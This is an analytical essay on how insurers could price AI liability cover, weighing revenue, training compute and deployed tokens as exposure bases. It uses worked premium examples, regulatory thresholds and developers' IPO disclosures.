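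The flat rates come directly from the premium equation. One insurer assumed that 0.20% of its customers would suffer a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800. The expected loss is therefore $99.60 per customer, and the premium is $153, of which 35% is the insurer's margin.

In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator where their numbers came from. Some used surveys and industry reports. Several copied their competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues describe in their slides on the research as using "someone else's guess." One insurer had received no claims in three years, and another took its trends from ten years of fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans.

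Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) combined these guesses in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* to try to extract information from them. They calculated 6,828 prices from 26 Californian rate schedules and worked backwards to the losses that the insurers seemed to expect. For a retailer with revenue of $50 million, they inferred a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. Averaging can cancel out independent errors, but it works less well when insurers copy one another. Woods and colleagues also found that prices fell as more insurers entered the market, so their loss estimates partly reflect competition.

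Cyber insurers have far more claims data now, but they still use revenue bands. A price list from IIABA (2023), an association of insurance agents, sorts customers by revenue for policies starting in 2024. Some insurers use a different measure for each kind of loss. hyperexponential, a company that sells pricing software, describes rates based on the number of personal records for privacy claims, the number of devices for network security, and revenue for business interruption, meaning income lost while systems are down. Revenue fits business interruption best, because a company that earns twice as much per day loses twice as much in a day's outage.

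### What insurers disclose about AI policies

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered by policies that neither mention nor exclude it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The premium for most insured AI risk therefore probably already depends on revenue, sales or payroll. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states.

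A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogued 14 such products in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured against declining model performance since 2018. Armilla, which launched a policy in 2025 with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, emphasises liability and hallucination (when a model presents something false as fact). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Testudo also have links to Lloyd's. Leung and colleagues counted a danger as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and caution that a stricter reading of the contracts would find much less cover.

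From January 1, 2027, Cowbell will sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. According to National Law Review, the policy may cover losses such as misdirected payments, exposed data, discrimination claims and runaway bills for AI use, but the article gives no rate or exposure base. Public accounts of the other four insurers' policies also omit both, so some of these insurers may charge by revenue and others by something else.

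More is public about how insurers assess the technology. They often run simulations to see how often a system makes errors. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, recommend using test scores in place of missing claims data. But even a better test only measures errors per task, so the insurer still needs an exposure base that reflects the number of tasks. An agent that makes one costly error in 10,000 tasks will make about five a year at a firm that gives it 50,000 tasks a year, and about 500 at a firm that gives it five million.

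For a business that uses AI, revenue is a poor substitute for that count. Two accountancy firms may both earn $20 million a year, one with no AI agents and the other with agents that file its clients' tax returns. An insurer that prices by revenue would charge them the same. The first firm's premium would also hardly change if it started using agents, and businesses are adopting them quickly. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. They suggest that insurers work with model providers to track each policyholder's use.

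### The market for developers in late 2026

The largest developers have ordinary general liability and cyber policies, but they cannot buy as much AI cover as they want. Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Journal that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers that specialise in AI put the developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage arm, also sees too little capacity for every kind of risk the AI boom is creating, though he expects this to change. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate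 on data, standards and catastrophe models.

Anthropic made a similar assessment when it filed to list its shares in October 2026. The company told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review). It also said it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, identifies more immediate problems. Anthropic has promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain losses, its directors' and officers' insurance is getting more expensive, and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

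For a company of this size, a $50 million policy has little financial value. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, more than 2,500 times as much. According to the Journal, developers buy specialist policies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to insure some of it. At such a low limit, almost any serious claim would use up the whole policy, so the premium depends mainly on the chance of one such claim and hardly at all on total losses, which an exposure base is supposed to track.

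### Revenue against the five tests

Revenue does best on the tests that concern measurement. It is as easy to audit as a manufacturer's sales, and a developer that sells shares has a strong reason not to understate it. A low figure would reduce its premium by a few million dollars but could cost its shareholders billions. Revenue can still be ambiguous when a cloud company resells a developer's model. The developer might record the full price customers pay or only its own share, depending on the contract and accounting rules. An insurer can settle this by defining revenue in the policy.

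Proportionality is a much bigger problem, and free users are the simplest example. Suppose two developers each have 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, so each earns $2.4 billion a year. One also has 90 million free users. If each subscriber adds $1 a year to expected losses and each free user adds only 10 cents, the developer without free users should expect annual losses of $10 million and the other $19 million, yet both would pay the same premium on a revenue base.

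A developer also earns no revenue from its own use of its models. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic told investors its growing use of AI in research may advance its models' capabilities faster than its safeguards. Revenue is a poor match for copyright suits over training data too, because they concern work that a developer does before the model earns anything.

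Revenue from different uses can also carry very different risks. A developer might charge the same for translating a menu as for having an agent move money between bank accounts. Hartford Steam Boiler could put each customer in a hazard class because each was one kind of business, such as a hospital, but a frontier developer sells to hospitals, banks and toy shops at once. An insurer could split the developer's revenue by customer industry. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, so the records for a rough split exist. Those records would not show whether a hospital uses the model to book appointments or to calculate doses.

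Prices cause a further error. Suppose a developer halves its price and its customers double their use.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Price per request | 1 cent | 0.5 cents |
| Revenue | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected losses, at $1 per 10,000 requests | $10 million | $20 million |
| Premium before expenses, at $10 per $1,000 of revenue | $10 million | $10 million |

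In year 2, the insurer collects half of what it needs. It could double the rate, but a competing developer that kept its price at 1 cent and still handles 100 billion requests would then pay $20 million for $10 million of expected losses. The example also assumes that the average request stays equally risky. Losses will less than double if the lower price mostly attracts trivial requests, but may more than double if it makes long-running agents affordable, and the insurer cannot tell from revenue alone which has happened.

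The Insurance Services Office favoured sales as an exposure base in 1986 partly because sales rise with inflation. But if a product gets cheaper while medical bills and jury awards keep rising, revenue per unit falls as claims become more expensive.

### Growth during the policy year

Revenue reflects a company's growth only if the insurer keeps measuring it. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter, so the first quarter must have brought in about $4.7 billion, more than all of 2025. It gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47% more than the second.

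If an insurer had covered Anthropic from January 1, 2026, at a hypothetical rate of $5 per $1,000 of the previous year's revenue, the premium would have been $23 million for the year, or $5.75 million a quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Fixed premium | Same rate on actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $5.75 million | $24 million |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.75 million | $58 million |
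| July to September | $17.0 billion | $5.75 million | $85 million |

Over nine months the insurer would have collected $17 million, about a tenth of the $166 million that the same rate on actual revenue would have produced. Expected losses may not have grown as fast as revenue, but the fixed premium would have been adequate only if they had stayed almost flat. Indian Express reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, which suggests much heavier use unless prices had risen sharply. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* notes that the company does not expect to keep growing at comparable rates. Slower growth would make the shortfall smaller, and if revenue fell, the fixed premium would be too high.

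An audit after the policy ends would correct the premium, but the insurer would carry the extra risk for months before receiving most of the money. Billing each quarter on reported revenue would be better, and a listed company has to publish the figure anyway.

Neither remedy works unless the policy limit grows with the developer's revenue, and insurers do not yet sell limits that high. If the limit is $50 million, the $166 million premium in the example is more than three times the most the insurer could pay. At today's limits, an insurer has to let the premium level off as revenue rises, as Hartford Steam Boiler did, or stop using revenue as the base.

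## Compute as an exposure base

The compute needed to answer a request doesn't depend on what the developer charges for it, so a compute base would avoid the errors that price changes cause in a revenue base. No insurer appears to use compute to set a frontier developer's premium, but *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests it as one input to a formula for dividing the cost of an AI catastrophe among developers. Governments use compute to decide which models need the most supervision.

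### Training, use and capacity

Training compute covers only the arithmetic used to make one model. Inference compute is the arithmetic models perform when people use them. Computing capacity is the arithmetic that all of a developer's chips, owned or rented, could perform.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips used × time × speed, or a formula based on the model's size and training data | An auditor with both estimates, or the cloud company that rents out the chips |
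| Inference compute | The same chip calculation for the chips that serve users | The cloud company, or an auditor with usage logs |
| Computing capacity | Number of chips × top speed, or annual spending | Financial auditors, chip sellers and landlords |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

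training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

For example, an H100, a common Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If 32,500 of them run for 90 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 10^26 operations.

The second method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside the model) × the number of training tokens. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens also takes about 10^26 operations.

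The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, reports that estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. An insurer would have to name one method in the policy, or the premium for the same model could be either $10 million or $20 million. *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the formula as more precise and often preferable.

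Agreeing on which operations to count is harder. The Commission counts all those that directly adjust the model's parameters or generate private training data, including any data the developer throws away. It leaves out safety evaluations and failed experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a run that crashes and restarts from an earlier point should count twice, and whether all use would count as training if a model kept learning after release. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for such decisions, but Erben and colleagues found no standard method that works for every kind of model. An insurer can write its own definition into the contract, but it may have to revise the definition as training methods change, and each revision would make the older data less useful.

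Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates of training compute and treat a gap of more than tenfold as a sign of false reporting. That might catch a developer hiding a large run, but a tenfold threshold is far too loose for setting a premium. A developer could also supply false inputs that agree with each other. Cloud companies' records are better evidence, because these companies already track chip use for billing. They resemble the union pension records used to check builders' payroll reports. Cloud records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google, and a developer could spread its training over several suppliers. Regulators may also lack the legal power to demand the records, especially since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. An insurer, however, can refuse to sell the policy unless the developer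 agrees to share them.

Inference compute is harder to track because it consists of a huge number of small jobs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but these work well only if the company running the model cooperates. Using a model takes roughly a third as many operations per token as training it, so inference on the trillion-parameter model would use as much compute as its training after about 50 trillion tokens. Inference compute is therefore close to a token count that gives larger models more weight.

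Computing capacity is the easiest of the three to see from outside, because chips need buildings and electricity. A developer's accounts also show how much it spends on compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But neither the number of chips nor the spending on them shows how much of the capacity went into training a dangerous model and how much into routine tasks such as summarising emails.

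### Why regulators chose training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard case for training compute. The measure is easy to calculate, tends to rise with capability, and is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods generally gets a weaker model. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, add that developers usually know the figure with high confidence in the last two weeks before the main training run begins. An insurer could therefore set a premium before the model exists, without the later correction that premiums based on payroll or revenue need.

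The EU and California both use training compute as a legal threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Legal effect | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | The model counts as a frontier model |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents |

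The EU's duties have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as one. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the threshold but that it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

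California's compute figure includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The catastrophic risks the law addresses include those that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. California uses compute to identify the models and a $500 million revenue test, which BillTrack50 describes, to identify the companies with the heaviest duties.

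A legal compute threshold only separates models above it from those below, so a developer has the same duties for a model trained with 2 × 10^27 operations as for one trained with 2 × 10^26. An exposure base, by contrast, determines how many times as much the developer should pay to insure the larger model.

### Whether losses grow in proportion to compute

A simple way to test this is to write

expected loss = k × C^β

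where C is training compute, k sets the overall level of losses, and β sets how quickly they rise with compute. An exposure base needs β = 1. In that case, a model trained with 10^26 operations has ten times the expected loss of one trained with 10^25, and should pay ten times as much. If β has any other value and the rate is right for the smaller model, the larger one pays the wrong price.

| β | Expected loss at 10^26, relative to 10^25 | Tenfold premium, relative to the correct one |
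|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 10 | Correct |
| 1.5 | 32 | About a third |

The direct way to find β is to compare claims with compute across many models, as Ferreira and Minikel did with claims and mileage, but there are far too few frontier models and claims to do this. The available evidence covers the link between compute and capability, which is only part of the relationship between compute and losses.

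*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability score. It then examines three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. On average, ten times as much compute added 0.39 points to the score, a bit more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

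A capability score has no natural unit, but Ho and colleagues also relate it to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Combining their two formulas gives

task length ∝ C^0.62

Ten times the compute therefore gives tasks about 4.2 times as long. The exponent ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 depending on the Llama family. Each family has only four models, but all three exponents are below 1.

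β would equal 0.62 only if expected losses were proportional to task length, and there is little reason to think they are. A more capable model probably makes fewer mistakes on the simple tasks customers already give it, so routine losses could fall as compute rises. Catastrophic losses could rise much faster than task length, and if they grew with the square of task length, β would be 1.24. A model might also be no help to someone building a biological weapon until it reaches a certain level of capability and a great deal of help afterwards, and no single value of β can describe such a jump.

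*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a separate exponent for each risk. In one of its experiments, the compute needed to make text classifiers resist attacks to a fixed standard rose with model size to the power of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Training compute rose faster, so defence needed less compute relative to training as the models grew. But the experiment measured the compute needed for defence rather than losses, and the authors say their results do not settle the question for frontier assistants. Earlier work cited in the paper found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoned training data, so different risks may well need different exponents.

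Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "poorly understood". According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compute predicts risk badly partly because it doesn't account for how widely people use a model. If two developers each train a model with 10^26 operations, and one has a million users while the other has 100 million, the second should expect roughly 100 times the routine losses.

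Training compute is even less suitable for a business that uses someone else's model. A small clinic and a national bank that use the same model would have the same number of exposure units. The business also probably doesn't know how much compute was used to train the model.

Training compute also has the temporal mismatch that Bouska described. A developer may train a model in one year and sell access to it for the next three. If the insurer charges only in the year of training, it is in the same position as the machine maker's insurer after sales stopped. The insurer could instead charge every year for each model still in service. That would fix the timing, but the number of exposure units would stay the same even if use of the model tripled during the year.

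### Compute as a rating variable

If losses rise more slowly than compute, an insurer can use a logarithmic scale, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the premium. The table compares this scale with two power laws. All three start from a hypothetical premium of $10 million at 10^25 operations.

| Training compute | Proportional, β = 1 | β = 0.62 | $5 million more for each tenfold increase |
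|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10^26 | $100 million | $42 million | $15 million |
| 10^27 | $1 billion | $174 million | $20 million |

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. This gives some support to the last column, but only if losses follow the capability score, which nobody has shown. The choice between these curves matters far more than the accuracy of the compute count, because at 10^27 operations the highest premium in the table is 50 times the lowest.

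If the price depends on the logarithm of compute, doubling the operations does not double the price, so compute is a rating variable and the insurer needs a different exposure base. For example, an insurer might start with a premium based on use and multiply it by 1 if the developer's largest model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, by 1.5 if it took between 10^25 and 10^26, and by 2 if it took more.

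Tiers like these also make measurement errors less important. If one method gives twice the compute of another, a premium proportional to compute doubles too. With tiers that each span a factor of ten, about seven in ten models would stay in the same tier, assuming they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The premium for the other three in ten would jump. For example, a developer that honestly estimates 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could, within the Commission's 30% margin, have used more than 1.2 × 10^26, which would put its model in the next tier.

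### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, but estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts the improvement at two to six times a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about three. Ho and colleagues estimate six, with a range from one to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that used the least compute to reach each level of capability, and finds a median of 16 and a weighted average of 60.

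Suppose the true figure is three, and a proportional rate produces a premium of $90 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

| When the developer trains the model | Compute needed for the same capability | Premium at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 × 10^26 | $90 million |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | $10 million |

The model in the last row can do everything the first one can, but its developer pays one-ninth as much. Within a year, a model with this capability would also fall below California's threshold, and within three years it would fall below the EU's. The danger may shrink somewhat in the meantime if people develop defences against what such models can do, but it is very unlikely to shrink at the same rate as the compute.

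An insurer could triple its rate per operation each year to compensate for falling compute needs, much as insurers that charged shops by floor area raised their rates for inflation. But the fall in compute needs is harder to measure than inflation. Ho's 80% interval includes annual declines by factors of 2, 10 and 50, which would require the insurer to raise its rate 4-fold, 100-fold and 2,500-fold, respectively, over two years.

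The same yearly adjustment may not suit every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ho, discussing the paper for Epoch AI, reports that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and the paper extrapolates far beyond them. If the pattern holds, large developers gain more from the same innovation than small ones do, so a single adjustment would be wrong for one or the other. Ho also thinks better training data may explain much of the progress, and a count of operations does not measure data quality.

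The leading developers don't keep their compute constant either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At a fixed rate per unit of compute, the leader's premium would rise 25-fold in two years. If efficiency also triples each year, the leader's training runs after two years would be equivalent to runs using 225 times the original compute with the old methods. If losses rise with that figure to the power of 0.62, they would grow about 29-fold. The leader's premium would then be nearly right, but only because ignoring efficiency gains happens to offset the error of assuming that losses rise in proportion to compute. A smaller developer that reached the leader's old capability two years late would still pay only a ninth of what it should.

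### Distillation, later training and longer thinking

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^26 operations for internal use and sells a distilled version that took 3 × 10^24. If the insurer charges only for the model on sale, the developer pays 3% of the large model's premium for a model that is nearly as capable. The Commission's guidelines would not fix this, because they leave the large model's training out of the small model's total. An insurer could charge for both models, but only if the same developer trained both. A company that distils a competitor's model gets most of its capability without paying premium on the compute used to train it.

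Further training after the main run can also add a lot of capability for little compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini beat many larger frontier models at coding and mathematics, even though its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. In 2025 they reported estimates that such later training used 10% to 20% of a model's training compute. Both the EU and California count these operations, but a premium proportional to compute would give them the same weight as any others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that developers change their models' parameters almost weekly, so the insurer would need to keep updating the count.

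The user can also make a model more capable by letting it think for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at the time of use (inference compute). A charge proportional to training compute would fall by 99%. The EU's threshold doesn't count inference compute. An insurer could add it to training compute, but there is no obvious way to weight the two, because an operation during training can affect every later user, while one during use affects a single answer.

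### Incentives created by a charge on compute

Basing premiums on compute could discourage developers from training very large models, just as charging by the mile gives people a reason to drive less. This is an advantage if those models are more dangerous to the public.

At today's policy limits, the effect would be tiny. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, so even a premium equal to Munich Re's $50 million limit would add only about 0.1% to that. The incentive would matter only if insurers sold much larger limits, or if a government made developers buy them.

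In that case, the charge would also make some safety work more expensive. The Commission does not count evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to misbehave, so an insurer using its definition would not charge for them. But the definition includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that adjusts the model's parameters. A charge on total capacity would be worse, since it would also cover every safety test. If insurers exempted safety work, developers would have a reason to label ordinary research as testing. Californian builders facing a similar incentive apparently moved wages into the cheaper class.

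Tiers give developers a reason to split up their training. Two models at 6 × 10^25 operations could each stay in a lower tier than one at 1.2 × 10^26, while a proportional charge would total the same either way. The insurer can prevent some avoidance, for instance by adding the compute together when a developer merges several models into one, as the Commission does. Moving a run to a foreign subsidiary should not help if the policy covers the whole group. Hidden runs are harder to deal with. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may learn to train dangerous models across many small, unmonitored clusters, which would make compute much easier to hide than defenders of compute as a measure have assumed.

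Even an honest developer would pay less after finding a more efficient method. If it reached the same capability with a third of the compute, its premium would fall by two-thirds, although its model would be no safer. Efficient methods may also increase the total danger, because they let more companies reach the same capability.

### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of training compute would accept much of this criticism, because they never proposed it as a precise measure of risk. Heim and Koessler see it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes a similar view and advises against using compute alone. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that compute, more than other measures, is both available before release and possible for outsiders to check.

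They also argue that the most advanced models still use the most compute despite better algorithms, because developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models. A threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, would therefore still cover these models. A fixed threshold would become less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26.

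Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold that applies to the company, and suggest basing it on total annual spending on AI research or compute. This suits insurance in one respect, because the policyholder is a company and may have many models, including some it never releases. It would also cover a developer that relies on small models and heavy inference compute. But spending on compute rises with the number of harmless requests a developer serves, so as a measure of catastrophic risk it has some of the same faults as revenue.

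Compute is much easier to justify as a filter than as an exposure base, because a filter does not depend on β. It only requires that the most dangerous models are usually among those trained with the most compute. An insurer could ask each applicant for the size of its largest training run and, above a certain level, test the model and inspect the developer's safeguards before quoting a price. Flagging a harmless model wastes the cost of an examination. Missing a dangerous one is far more expensive, and distillation and better algorithms make such misses more likely each year. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by ETO AGORA, acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. An insurer should therefore also examine any model that does unusually well on tests of dangerous capabilities, however little compute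 it took to train.

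## Deployed tokens as an exposure base

The number of deployed tokens rises with every request, whereas a model's training compute stays the same however many people use it. Developers already count tokens to bill their customers. A token count also includes free use, which a revenue base misses. Its main weaknesses are that the risk of a token depends heavily on what the model is doing, and that a developer can count only the tokens that pass through systems it can monitor.

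### How developers count and bill tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, before a language model processes it. The model also generates its answer as tokens. According to OpenAI, a token of English text averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

The token count includes more than the text users see. OpenAI also counts the markers that separate messages, descriptions of the tools a model can use, and images. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these add to the output count even though users do not see them.

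Business customers usually pay by the token, and the price depends on the type of token. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Cached tokens, which are text stored from an earlier request, cost $0.25 per million. Batch processing halves all three prices.

An insurer that charges by the token has to specify which kinds of token it counts. Suppose an agent completes a task in 50 steps. At each step it reads the same 100,000-token file, which comes from the cache after the first step, and writes 1,000 tokens.

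| What the insurer counts | Tokens for the task |
|---|---|
| Everything | 5,050,000 |
| Everything except cached tokens | 150,000 |
| Output only | 50,000 |

The largest token count for the same work is about 100 times the smallest. Output tokens are probably the best choice, because a model can do harm only through what it writes and does, and rereading a file 49 times adds little danger.

### The proposal to price by usage

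In July 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × usage × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity, probability and usage make up the ordinary premium equation, with usage as the exposure base. The other factors are rating variables. The system factor reflects the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor reflects the industry it works in, since a mistake usually costs more in finance than in stock control. The accumulation factor adds a charge for the chance that one cause produces many claims at once, known as accumulation risk. The insurer would also have to add its expenses, which the formula leaves out.

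For example, suppose an insurer expects one claim per trillion tokens, costing $50,000 on average. The pure premium is then 5 cents per million tokens. A financial adviser whose agents use 20 billion tokens a year has an expected annual loss of $1,000. If the factors are 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for finance and 1.1 for accumulation, and the profit margin is 5%, the premium is $1,389 before expenses. A similar firm that uses ten times as many tokens pays $13,895, even if both firms have the same revenue.

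Trout and colleagues would like insurers to measure usage directly by counting the requests a business sends to a model (API calls) or the tokens it processes. Light users would stop subsidising heavy ones, which could make cover affordable for small deployments. They compare this with vehicle telematics, but present it as a goal rather than current practice.

The developer or cloud company that runs the model could supply the data automatically. Besides token counts, Trout and colleagues list the model version, how often safeguards block a request, whether the customer has switched off content filters, which tools an agent uses and whether it stops for human approval when it should. Most of these describe how carefully the model is used rather than how much, so they belong among the rating variables.

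### When the developer is the policyholder

The proposal concerns businesses that use AI. A policy for the developer would cover claims arising from all its customers' use, so the developer's usage would be the sum of theirs.

Unlike revenue, the number of tokens does not depend on their price, which can change quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index of token prices that fell from more than $2 per million in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September. An insurer charging a fixed percentage of revenue would have collected less than half as much premium per token in early September as in June.

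Using tokens also avoids the ambiguity in how developers record revenue from resold models. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and OpenAI records only its share of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The number of tokens is the same under either method. But the developer may need the cloud company's records to count them, and the policy should state that the exposure base includes resold tokens.

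The sector and system factors become harder to apply under a developer's policy, because the insurer has to average them over all the developer's customers. The claims are also less independent. Leung and colleagues point out that a failure in one widely used model can cause losses at many businesses at once, and all the claims against the developer then go to the same insurer.

An insurer must also decide whether to count tokens from the developer's own use. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Google's software developers were processing half a trillion tokens a day through AI tools in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went to training,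 research and internal use. Counting only customers' tokens would miss the internal use, but an insurer that counted every token would charge the same rate for a programmer's test as for a public chatbot, although an internal test rarely harms an outsider.

Tokens track growth far better than training compute does. Google (2025) reported in October 2025 that customers were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through direct access to its models. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) put the figure above 16 billion, and by October 2026 it was 32 billion, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. An insurer that had fixed a one-year premium on the first figure would have been insuring more than four times as many tokens by the end of the year. It could avoid this by billing monthly for the tokens processed, since developers count them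 continuously.

### Whether incidents rise as fast as use

If losses per token change quickly, the insurer has to keep changing the rate. Trout and colleagues looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They used public data to build an index of incidents and an index of usage for 2023 to 2025.

| Index | Series | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database | Publicly reported incidents involving generative or frontier AI |
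| Incidents | OpenAI disclosures | Average of notices received under an EU law on online platforms, moderation actions on the company's own initiative, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children |
| Incidents | Anthropic disclosures | Average of account bans and reports to the same centre |
| Incidents | Lawsuits | Suits involving generative or frontier AI |
| Usage | Gemini | Monthly users |
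| Usage | ChatGPT | Weekly users |
| Usage | ChatGPT messages | Daily messages, from 2024 |
| Usage | Tokens | Tokens served across providers |
| Usage | Business spending | Annual spending on access to frontier models |

They divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results within each index. They counted business spending twice to balance four measures that mostly reflect consumers. They left out developers' total revenue because free use distorts it and subscription income is a poor guide to how heavily people use a model.

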